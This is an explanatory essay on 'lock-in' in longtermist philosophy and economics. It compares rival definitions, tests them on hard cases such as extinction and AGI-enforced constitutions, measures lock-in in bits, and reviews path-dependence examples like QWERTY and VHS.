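# Lock-in: the indefinite closing of future possibilities, and whether it is good or bad in itself

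## What lock-in means and where the idea comes from

In philosophy and long-term strategy, lock-in is a change after which a well-informed observer would expect some important feature of the long-term future to stay indefinitely within a much smaller set of possibilities. The feature might be civilisation's guiding values, its governing institutions, or the division of power among its members. Most writers on the subject treat lock-in as a danger, although the locked-in feature need not be bad.

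The philosopher William MacAskill describes a hypothetical case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. One country or alliance comes to dominate the world after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It writes a constitution and wants it to last forever. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, and puts the police and the army, by then mostly machines, under that AGI's direction. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The AGIs enforcing the constitution learn and change over time, so the regime regularly reloads the original version to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up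 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the matter to the Supreme Court.

Nobody can vote these enforcers out, and they never die or change their minds. Before the constitution took effect, a great many forms of government were possible in the far future. Afterwards only a narrow range is possible, and nothing within the arrangement will widen it again. This is true whether the constitution guarantees free speech and regular elections to every other office or compels everyone to worship one god.

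### The basic concepts

This case involves two kinds of lock-in. Value lock-in is lock-in of the values held by those with the power to shape the future, here the enforcers and whoever gave them their goals. Institutional lock-in is lock-in of rules, offices or distributions of power, whatever people come to value. Either can occur without the other. MacAskill considers a future in which defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, so the groups who settle space first can keep their territory indefinitely. Their descendants might change all their opinions without changing the division of territory. All the powerful people in the world might also permanently adopt a single moral outlook and still keep reorganising their governments.

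Interest in lock-in comes largely from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, according to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of his 2022 book. Much of the case for longtermism rests on how large the future could be. Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice* that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and that the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. A change that affects every later generation might therefore matter more than almost anything whose effects end with the people now alive. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. One can worry about a world government that can't be removed without accepting either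 view, but longtermists have written most of the literature on lock-in.

Nobody knows how the far future will go, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example that includes lock-in. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they refuse, there is a 1% chance of extinction this century. If they agree, that risk falls to zero, but the new government locks in more authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a world government is worth 100 when humanity survives and extinction is worth 0, refusing has an expected value of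 0.99 × 100 = 99, and agreeing has an expected value of 1 × 95 = 95. By this calculation, the governments should refuse despite the risk of extinction.

The numbers are assumed, and the result depends heavily on the words "at every later time". If each period of the future has equal value and the authoritarian controls end after a fraction *f* of civilisation's lifetime, agreeing is worth 100 − 5*f*, which is more than 99 whenever *f* is below one fifth. In a future of 500 million years, the controls would have to last 100 million years before refusal became the better choice. A thousand-year tyranny would be terrible for those who lived under it, but it would barely change the result. This is why longtermists consider it important whether any political or moral arrangement could really be permanent.

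An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a definition in terms of extinction alone would be too narrow, because analysts are also concerned about outcomes such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. Greaves notes that someone who judged such a takeover shortly after it happened could not be certain that it was permanent, since the dictatorship might turn out to be short-lived. The same difficulty applies to claims about lock-in, so the working definition above concerns what a well-informed observer would expect, which may differ from what eventually happens.

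Lock-in and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. Extinction is about as complete as a lock-in could be. The world government in the example above is also a lock-in, but it is not an existential catastrophe, because a loss of 5% is hardly drastic. A permanent and effective ban on slavery would be a lock-in that most people would welcome.

Another distinction is between what is good as a means and what is good in itself. A vaccination is good as a means, because it prevents illness. Something is good in itself if it is good apart from any consequences, and happiness is the usual example. Philosophers also call such things "finally" or "intrinsically" good, and they draw the same distinction for what is bad. In the earlier example of the permanent constitution, a critic who objects to a clause permitting slavery is objecting to the contents. A critic who objects that nobody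 will ever be able to correct a mistake in it, whatever its clauses, thinks the lock-in is bad as a means, since the harm comes from the uncorrected mistakes. To think the lock-in bad in itself, one must hold that people who cannot alter their constitution have lost something even if it contains no mistakes and they would never wish to alter it. Intuition is a poor guide here, because anyone who pictures an unalterable constitution is likely to picture its mistakes as well.

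### How the idea developed

Economists such as Brian Arthur and Paul David used the term earlier for markets in which people settle on one technology and then find it costly to switch. *What is Lock-In?*, a survey by Formation Research, a group that works on the risks of lock-in, gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example and calls it a suboptimal layout for typing in English. A related idea is vendor lock-in, in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. Neither kind of lock-in has to be permanent. Longtermists keep the idea that an early choice can outlast the reasons for it, but extend the period from decades to millions of years.

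Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, contributed one of the main ideas behind lock-in without using the term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), based on informal remarks from 2002, describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which Bostrom calls a singleton. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of the Earth. A singleton also need not be a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight, and a moral code that has spread to everyone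 and whose followers enforce it on one another.

Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot end. But when one state among many goes bad, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, so none of these remedies would work. He added that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies allowed it to suppress every internal challenge.

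A singleton is different from lock-in. An all-powerful world republic could rewrite its laws every year, and then only the existence of a single highest authority would be fixed. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton, as with the star systems, where many separate powers hold their territory indefinitely because none can take another's.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* connected the idea to existential risk, which Ord defined as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord wrote that losing this potential means becoming locked into a bad set of futures, and that we can sort existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future become locked in. The result might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Formation Research recounts that Ord divided these dystopias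 into three types. In the first, nobody wants the world they live in, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In the third, people want the world they have and are wrong to want it. MacAskill's constitution could belong to the second type if the population resents it, to the third if the population has come to approve of it, or it could be no dystopia at all. Ord's scheme had no place for a lock-in that turns out well, because he was classifying catastrophes.

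The idea reached a much larger audience with MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). As Reason quotes it, the book defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, "persist for an extremely long time". MacAskill compares history to molten glass. Society is still soft enough to take many shapes, but at some point it may set and become much harder to change. The result could be beautiful or deformed, or the glass could shatter first. His historical model is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed and the culture could have developed in several directions. By the Song dynasty, its direction was fixed. MacAskill believes the whole world is now in a similar period of openness, which AI could end. Writing allowed ideas to influence society for thousands of years, and he thinks AI might extend that to millions.

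The Chinese example falls short of lock-in as defined here, since MacAskill says that ideological change was still possible under the Song, though much more difficult. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is and elsewhere in the book describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous. Schliesser also points out that the Hundred Schools coincided with the Warring States period, when no empire ruled China. He infers that anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, whereas MacAskill concentrates on technology. The objection about measurement weakens the glass metaphor more than the idea of lock-in, which requires only that several possibilities are open now. They could be open even if the present is no more fluid than the past. The point about empire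 is harder to dismiss because it concerns what would cause lock-in.

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's book mixes up two different processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the second, nobody is in charge, and long competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common. Either process could produce a lock-in, and the permanent constitution is an example of the first.

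Much of the later discussion builds on *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which Lukas Finnveden first posted online in October 2022. The paper defines lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Beforehand the outcome is notably uncertain, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. This report's working definition follows that one, though rival definitions classify hard cases differently. The paper deals mostly with whether extremely stable institutions are technically feasible, and much less with how likely or desirable they are.

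In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill praises this definition but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because no sharp line separates lock-in from other cases in which early events shape later ones. He prefers "persistent path dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred and that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime. For example, if the United States and China competed for lasting dominance, the winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is.

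Two essays from January 2026 drew practical conclusions. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who take the long view should not aim only to prevent existential catastrophe, because smaller permanent differences, like the 5% in the example above, can matter as much as catastrophe. Forethought's *Viatopia* recommends that society aim for a halfway state that keeps many good futures within reach. One candidate is the "long reflection", a stable period of debate about what a good future would be. In May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson observed in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that longtermists who had once concentrated on extinction now often worried more about extreme concentrations of power.

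### Three separate questions

Writers on lock-in often move between three different questions without saying so. The permanent constitution makes them easier to separate. The conceptual question is whether the constitution counts as lock-in if its enforcers could repeal it but never will, or if it lasts ten thousand years and then collapses. The factual question is whether anyone, human or machine, could keep a constitution in place for millions of years despite error, rebellion, outside rivals and slow changes in the enforcers' own goals. The question of value is whether anything has gone wrong if the constitution is permanent and every clause in it is just.

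Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. A person might believe that a permanent world order would be terrible and also that no one will ever manage to build one. Someone else might think it feasible and object only to its particular rules.

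## Rival definitions of lock-in, tested on hard cases

Writers on lock-in have used at least five definitions of it. All five would cover an immortal tyrant whom nobody could ever overthrow and who had no power to relent. The definitions differ on whether extinction counts, and on whether a society is locked in if its people could change it but don't. They also differ on whether the permanent constitution counts as lock-in if the machines that enforce it could repeal it at any moment but never will.

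### Five definitions

Ord's *The Precipice* introduced lock-in as something that happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Value lock-in* (2022) applies the same test to values alone, defining value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Both definitions concern ability, so applying them requires establishing what somebody could do.

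In a 2023 interview with Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, Lukas Finnveden defined lock-in without mentioning ability. On this definition, which Finnveden calls "predictable stability", a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Formation Research adapted the idea by dropping the probability and requiring only that a feature stay constant, within certain bounds, from one time until a much later one. Without the bounds almost nothing would qualify, since bricks fall out of walls and even a totalitarian regime revises some of its doctrines. But nobody could confirm a lock-in under this version until the long period was over, because it depends on what actually stays constant.

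In *Value lock-in notes*, the physicist Jess Riedel (2021) reviewed arguments for and against the technical feasibility of value lock-in. Formation Research draws a definition from these notes that uses Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Under this definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. The definition is easier to compare with the others if it covers any agency, human or machine.

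MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* defines lock-in as an event that makes one or more value systems persist for an extremely long time. This definition also concerns values but doesn't require a single agency. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* paraphrases it more narrowly, as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. A small sect that kept its faith for a million years without influencing anyone would have a persistent value system, but its values would control few actions.

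The fifth definition, from *AGI and Lock-in*, is a fall in uncertainty. There is "notable uncertainty" about an important feature's long-run outcome before a given time, and "significantly reduced" uncertainty after it. The paper also defines a special case, global value lock-in. Beforehand, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it. A lock-in need not last as long as civilisation does. One that ended after a billion years, when civilisation from Earth met aliens, would still count.

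Finnveden's two definitions are easy to confuse because both depend on prediction. Predictable stability requires a feature to stay as it is, while falling uncertainty requires only that its eventual outcome become clear. Suppose two powers sign an unbreakable treaty under which they share the world for ten thousand years and then hand it permanently to one particular family. The present division of power won't last, but the long-run outcome is no longer in doubt. A feature can also be predictably stable without any fall in uncertainty. People have always needed food and will probably go on needing it for a very long time, but no event made this predictable, so there was no moment of lock-in.

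### The well-informed observer

A definition of lock-in in terms of uncertainty has to specify whose uncertainty it means. If anyone's would do, a regime could lock itself in merely by convincing people that it would last forever. Fully objective probability fails too if the laws of physics settle every event in advance, because the probability of each outcome would always have been 0 or 1, and no event could make the future less uncertain.

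*AGI and Lock-in* therefore uses a "pseudo-objective" probability, the probability that an imaginary observer would give after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This observer is extremely well informed, but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random.

This lets us separate two kinds of doubt. Suppose a historian gives the permanent constitution a 50% chance of lasting a million years. She may believe that constitutions of this kind either almost always last or almost always fail, without knowing which. Then there is a 50% chance that the constitution is locked in. Or she may be confident that about half of them last, for reasons that can't be predicted. Then the constitution isn't locked in, because even the ideal observer couldn't tell whether it will last. Further research could settle the question only in the first case.

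How much the observer knows is still rather vague. An observer who knew every general's private plans might foresee a coup years ahead, so uncertainty would fall during the planning rather than at the coup. One who knew only the general patterns of history might not foresee it until it began. The paper lists a few things that the observer can't predict, but it doesn't draw an exact line, so the date of a lock-in will often be imprecise. Nobody has records of a million civilisations either, so in practice a claim that something is locked in is a human estimate of what this observer would think.

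### Seven hard cases

The table below applies the five definitions to seven cases. "Yes" means that the case counts as lock-in.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Very probably lasts | One dominant agency has stable values | An event makes values persist | Uncertainty falls sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A dictator who could change course but never will | Depends whose abilities count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
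| A population designed to approve of its rulers | Unclear | Yes | Only if the rulers act as one | Yes | Yes |
| A thoughtful society unlikely to change its mind | No | Yes | Only if it acts as one | Yes, if long reflection is an "event" | Yes, if it could have concluded otherwise |
| An endless boom-and-bust cycle | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Depends on the feature | No | No | Yes, for the overall pattern |
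| Which of two powers becomes dominant | No | No | No | No | Depends how much it settles |
| The Great Wall of China | No | Yes, on Formation Research's version | No | No | No |

#### Extinction

Ord counts human extinction as a lock-in, and so does *AGI and Lock-in*. The definitions that concern values leave it out, because after extinction there is no agency with stable values and no human value system persists. Extinction would also end any existing value lock-in. Omitting extinction is a serious gap in those definitions if the worry is losing future possibilities, because few events would remove more of them.

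In an essay for Forethought on persistent path dependence, MacAskill considers what might follow if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances are one half, there is a one in four chance that the region stays empty. Someone who had been 95% sure before the extinction that the region would contain some civilisation would then be only 75% sure. Extinction would therefore settle whether there will be humans but make it less certain whether there will be anyone at all, so a claim of lock-in needs to name the feature that has become fixed.

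#### Unable or unwilling

Suppose an immortal dictator with a perfectly loyal army could call free elections tomorrow but never will. Change is almost impossible for the dictator's subjects, though the dictator could bring it about with one order. Whether this counts as lock-in under Ord's definition depends on whose abilities matter, and *AGI and Lock-in* rejects the definition for that reason. The problem is harder when the rulers are machines. Finnveden told Future Matters that much of the case for the possibility of lock-in rests on building AI systems with stable preferences, and that for such systems it makes little sense to distinguish strongly between being unable to change something and being set against changing it.

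The same problem arises for people who can edit their own minds, a possibility MacAskill discusses for Forethought. Someone might give themselves a desire to obey a religious teacher, and a second desire to keep the first. Only these new desires would stop them from reversing the edit. It seems arbitrary to say either that this person can go back or that they can't.

The difference between being unable to change something and choosing not to matters a great deal in ordinary life. A prisoner and a hermit may spend the same number of years in one room, but only the prisoner can complain of being kept there. That is a good reason to consider ability when judging how free people are. It is a weaker reason to include ability in a definition of lock-in, which is meant to identify when the long-term future becomes settled, because the outcome can be the same whether people are unable to change it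 or choose not to.

*AGI and Lock-in* offers a way to keep some of the information in Ord's definition, by specifying what an arrangement is stable against. The dictator's regime might be stable against everything except the dictator's own decisions. It would then survive invasion and revolt, and its future would depend on how likely the dictator is to change their mind. MacAskill accepts that a real dictator might hand over power or reflect at length, in which case many futures would remain open. He doubts this is likely, because dictators face no pressure to justify their moral views and never have to hear an opposing argument. So a dictatorship isn't a lock-in merely because one person holds all the power. The case in the table stipulates that the dictator will never change course, but an actual observer would have to estimate how likely that is.

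A population designed to endorse its ruler is a harder case for Ord's definition. MacAskill thinks a dictator's citizens would more likely be like this after the arrival of AGI, because the ruler would have had them made that way. He contrasts this with the dictatorship people usually imagine, in which much of the public secretly hates the regime, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*. A regime with designed citizens could do without surveillance and even win every honest election it held. It is unclear whether change would be easy, because every citizen has the power to vote for someone else, or impossible, because none is capable of wanting to. A definition based on expectations avoids this dispute, because an observer only needs to know how people will vote.

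This case also counts against Riedel's definition. MacAskill points out that lock-in doesn't require a dictator. If each generation can choose the preferences of the next, ordinary societies might make sure that their descendants share the moral norms of the day. Values could then be fixed across the world without any dominant agency. *AGI and Lock-in* gives another example that a singleton definition can't cover. If many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, global coordination could become permanently impossible, which would lock in the absence of a singleton.

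Ord's definition does better than its rivals, however, on the thoughtful society. Finnveden describes a very democratic society whose members are open-minded and have already worked through every argument they could think of. They would listen to a new one, but probably won't hear any that changes their minds. Most people would hesitate to call this society locked in, and Ord's definition doesn't count it as locked in, because its members can change their laws whenever they like. If lock-in is defined as predictable stability, the society is locked in without qualification.

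The falling-uncertainty definition counts the thoughtful society as locked in only if it could have reached other conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves open the possibility that most humans would end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good after thinking for long enough. If so, the ideal observer would have known the result before the debate began, so there would have been no uncertainty to remove. A moral view that every reflective society eventually adopts would be extremely stable, but adopting it would not be a lock-in under this definition. This is an advantage over the predictable-stability definition, which can't distinguish an inevitable outcome from one that early events happened to bring about.

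#### Change within limits

MacAskill uses boom-and-bust cycles to show why persistence is an awkward test for lock-in. In his example, a civilisation alternates forever between roughly seven hundred years of prosperity and three hundred years of collapse, with some variation in the length of each. The civilisation is stable if the feature of interest is the cycle, but not if it is prosperity, which disappears every few centuries. A strict standard of persistence excludes this civilisation even though it clearly has no way out of its pattern, while a loose standard admits many things that nobody would call lock-in.

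Error bounds don't help much here. Formation Research sets them case by case, by asking whether we would still call the feature fundamentally the same. This assumes an answer to the question the bounds were supposed to settle.

The definition based on falling uncertainty works better here. The observer can predict that about 70% of all future years will be prosperous, though not whether the millionth year will be, since small variations in the cycles add up. Before the pattern set in, that share might have been anything. The definition still requires choosing an important feature to ask about, and for anyone who cares about the long-term future, the share of prosperous years is more important than the state of affairs in a particular year.

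The contest between two great powers is a more extreme example, because the winner's system of government might eventually change beyond recognition. No definition that requires something to persist can cover it. The fact that one side won will remain true forever, but only in the trivial sense that the result of every football match does. A definition based on falling uncertainty can cover the contest, provided that who wins settles enough about what happens much later.

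#### The Great Wall

Formation Research gives the Great Wall of China (2,600 years old) and the pyramids of Giza (about 4,500) as examples of lock-in under its definition. It calls such cases "neutral" and sets them aside because no one is trying to make them more or less stable. The definition is too broad to identify something worth worrying about, though it works as a description of physical stability. Other definitions avoid this problem because Ord's is limited to "key aspects" of the future and the one in *AGI and Lock-in* to important features of it.

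The wall also shows how much depends on the error bounds. Most of what survives dates from the Ming dynasty, between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries. The wall is 2,600 years old only if one counts a succession of walls in different places as a single wall. Someone determined to find continuity in a constitution or a religion could likewise count its successive versions as one.

### Lock-in comes in degrees

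The phrases "notable uncertainty" and "significantly reduced" have no exact thresholds. Information theory provides a way to see what this means, because it measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Suppose that eight value systems are equally likely to guide civilisation in the long run. The uncertainty is 3 bits, the same as for three coin tosses. Then an event, say a war or the writing of a constitution, raises one system's probability to 93% and leaves the other seven with 1% each. The uncertainty falls to about 0.56 bits, a drop of more than four fifths. This is a clear case of lock-in, even though there is still a 7% chance that one of the other systems will prevail.

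A weaker event might raise one system to 30% and leave the others at 10% each. The favourite's chances have more than doubled, but the uncertainty has fallen only from 3 bits to about 2.85, and all eight systems are still serious possibilities. Events can fall anywhere on a continuous range between these two, with no natural point at which lock-in begins. This is why MacAskill regards lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

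The same arithmetic applies to the contest between two powers. Suppose each is equally likely to win. If one wins, its distant successors have a 60% chance of being democratic, and if the other wins, the chance is 30%. Before the contest, the overall chance of democracy is 45% and the uncertainty is 0.99 bits. Afterwards the uncertainty is either 0.97 or 0.88 bits, so the distant future is almost as hard to predict as before. The contest matters, because the chance of democracy differs by 30 percentage points depending on who wins, but it isn't a lock-in under the uncertainty definition. If the figures were 95% and 5%, the uncertainty would drop from 1 bit to about 0.29 whichever side won, and the contest would be a lock-in even if every office and law later changed. MacAskill's example supports the uncertainty definition only if the real figures are closer to the second pair.

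These numbers depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. If each of the eight value systems contains a thousand equally likely sects, there are about 13 bits of uncertainty at the start and about 10.5 after the war. The fall is still about 2.4 bits, but it is now less than a fifth of the total. Whether that is a "significant" reduction depends on whether the differences between sects matter. The measure also gives the same result whether the winning value system is the best of the eight or the worst.

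Lock-in can also happen gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a group that first makes society stable in other ways without committing itself to particular values. Over hundreds of years of reflection, the group becomes more confident of its values and less likely ever to depart from them. Most of the possibilities open at the start are gone by the end, though the lock-in doesn't happen in any single year.

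### Values and institutions

Several of these definitions apply only to values, but others are wider. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 definition, in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes, covers who is in power as well as which ideologies dominate. *Beyond Existential Risk* separately lists values, institutional arrangements and distributions of power as things that might become effectively permanent. The wider definitions are better because values and institutions can become fixed independently of each other.

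Institutions can become fixed while values remain open. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a machine could preserve goals such as civilisation always making its decisions democratically. That procedure would remain even if voters were devout in one millennium and atheist in the next, or gave animals the vote and later took it away. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a similar case in which two countries agree by treaty that all their military and police machines will be loyal to the treaty, and each can verify that the other has complied. The treaty could then bind both countries long after they had forgotten why they wanted it.

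The enforcing machines' values permanently favor upholding the treaty, so these examples involve value lock-in in a narrow sense. But global value lock-in requires every powerful actor to hold values from a much smaller set, and the voters and governments in these examples are powerful actors whose values can still change in almost any direction. Some institutional lock-ins, such as the division of star systems that nobody can conquer, don't need loyal enforcers.

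Values can also become fixed while institutions stay open. MacAskill imagines religious zealots who alter their minds to become so certain of their faith that no evidence could ever rationally change it. He suspects the practice might spread beyond extremists, because communities could press their members to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community condemns. A world of such believers might have bishops, then elected councils, then no government. People would argue bitterly over each reform without ever questioning the faith it was supposed to serve.

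The difference affects what could prevent each kind of lock-in. Regular elections and term limits would do nothing about a faith that every voter holds with certainty, and open debate would do little about a territorial division that most people already think unjust but can't undo.

Some cases fall between the two. The values that MacAskill thinks might persist include some that specify how they should be revised. If everyone permanently accepts that open debate should settle moral questions, the commitment to debate is fixed, but the conclusions can still change. If people lose interest in debate but machines still enforce it, the commitment survives as an institution.

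### The best available definition and its main defect

The falling-uncertainty definition fits most of these cases better than its rivals do. It includes extinction, rulers who won't change course and values fixed without any ruler, and it excludes ancient walls and outcomes that were always going to happen. These results support the working definition given at the start, which adds only that the feature should be expected to stay within the smaller set of possibilities indefinitely. A regime that would end only when it met powerful aliens or ran out of usable resources would still qualify, because "indefinitely" doesn't mean forever.

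*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges the main defect of this definition, which is that it doesn't separate a rash decision to fix somebody's current opinions in place from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains willing to reconsider. The uncertainty could fall from 3 bits to 0.56 whether a general seizes power and orders an army of machines to enforce his prejudices forever, or a free people debates for ten thousand years and comes to agree. Finnveden told Future Matters that the definition can't be used to tell desirable futures from undesirable ones, and suggested that people who want to do so should distinguish more carefully between types of stability and of government.

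An obvious remedy is to restore the part of Ord's definition that requires people to be unable to change the arrangement even if they wanted to. The thoughtful society would then no longer count as locked in, but neither would the population designed to love its rulers, whose members could vote them out at any election. The two populations may have the same legal powers and be equally unlikely to use them. They differ in how they came by their opinions, which no definition based only on abilities or future probabilities can take into account.

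## How lock-in differs from temporary path dependence

Economists' examples of lock-in usually last for decades or centuries, and many have already ended. They therefore show both how an early accident can determine a later outcome and what can undo that outcome.

### How a market tips

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers, called R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S-agents, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns: each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, engineers may learn from experience with it, or users may benefit from having the same equipment as their neighbours.

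| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | *a*ᵣ + *r* × (number using A) | *b*ᵣ + *r* × (number using B) |
| S-agent | *a*ₛ + *s* × (number using A) | *b*ₛ + *s* × (number using B) |

Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its payoff for R-agents and *s* to its payoff for S-agents. An S-agent chooses A over B once A's lead in users exceeds (*b*ₛ − *a*ₛ)/*s*, and an R-agent chooses B over A once B's lead exceeds (*a*ᵣ − *b*ᵣ)/*r*.

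Suppose that everyone values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. When one technology is 21 users ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, which outweighs a preference of 2 for the other. From then on, both types of buyer choose the leader, and the gap grows with every purchase. Until then, A's lead follows a random walk, rising by one when an R-agent arrives and falling by one when an S-agent does, with each equally likely. One technology is certain to get 21 users ahead eventually, after 441 purchases on average. Each starts with an even chance of getting there first, but if A gets seven users ahead, its chance rises to two in three.

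Early luck affects the final market shares only because returns increase. With constant returns, R-agents always buy A, S-agents always buy B, and the market approaches an even split whatever the first buyers did. With diminishing returns, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind, so the shares also even out. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes an island where many people acquire cars at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might permanently settle which side they drive on.

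Arthur's lock-in fits the definition based on falling uncertainty. An observer who doesn't know the order of the buyers gives A an even chance at first and later becomes almost certain which technology will win. The result is also permanent, but only because Arthur left out most of the things that might reverse it. No third technology appears, and nobody owns the losing one or has a reason to promote it. Arthur notes that a large subsidy could drive out the winner, though a small one could not revive the loser. Governments can also move everyone at once, as Sweden did when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one morning in 1967.

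### The keyboard dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the standard keyboard as a real example. The typewriter that Christopher Sholes began developing in the 1860s jammed when its typebars clashed, so he rearranged the keys. Remington's mechanics completed the layout in 1873 and put the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. The United States probably had only about 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon found ways to avoid the jamming, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by 1905 the main makers of those machines also offered QWERTY.

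David attributes this to touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's layout. A typist's skill is useful only on a matching machine, so every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and every new machine gave typists a reason to learn the layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David thought the market had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

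In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter version in Reason, describes a Navy experiment in which fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75%, and eighteen who had further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But for the QWERTY group alone, the Navy averaged the first four tests to get the starting speed, which cut that group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who kept practising on QWERTY.

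The two economists also calculate that a ten-day payback implies a return of about 2,200% a year, and doubt that employers with large typing pools would have turned it down. David had suggested that they might because a trained typist can take the skill to another firm. That risk would deter an employer from an investment that took years to pay off, but it would hardly matter if the training paid for itself in a fortnight.

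Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on whether QWERTY is much worse than its rivals. They conclude that it is about as good as any alternative. Chance may still have helped QWERTY win, because if several layouts were equally good, merit alone can't explain why this one prevailed.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that they thought other economists had confused. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, which may be harmless. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better option that they knew about or could have known about.

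Liebowitz and Margolis think the first two are common and the third is rare, because people can usually profit by ending an avoidable mistake. They illustrate this with Arthur's example, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis suppose instead that A and B are towns, each owned by a single landlord, where firms benefit from having other firms nearby. If a hundred firms will eventually come, B's landlord can profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones and A's landlord only 1,450, so the better town's landlord can outbid the other.

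Their main historical example is the contest between Betamax and VHS home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and it was outselling Betamax within months of the launch of a four-hour VHS machine in 1977. Betamax lost its early lead once buyers had a good enough reason to choose VHS instead.

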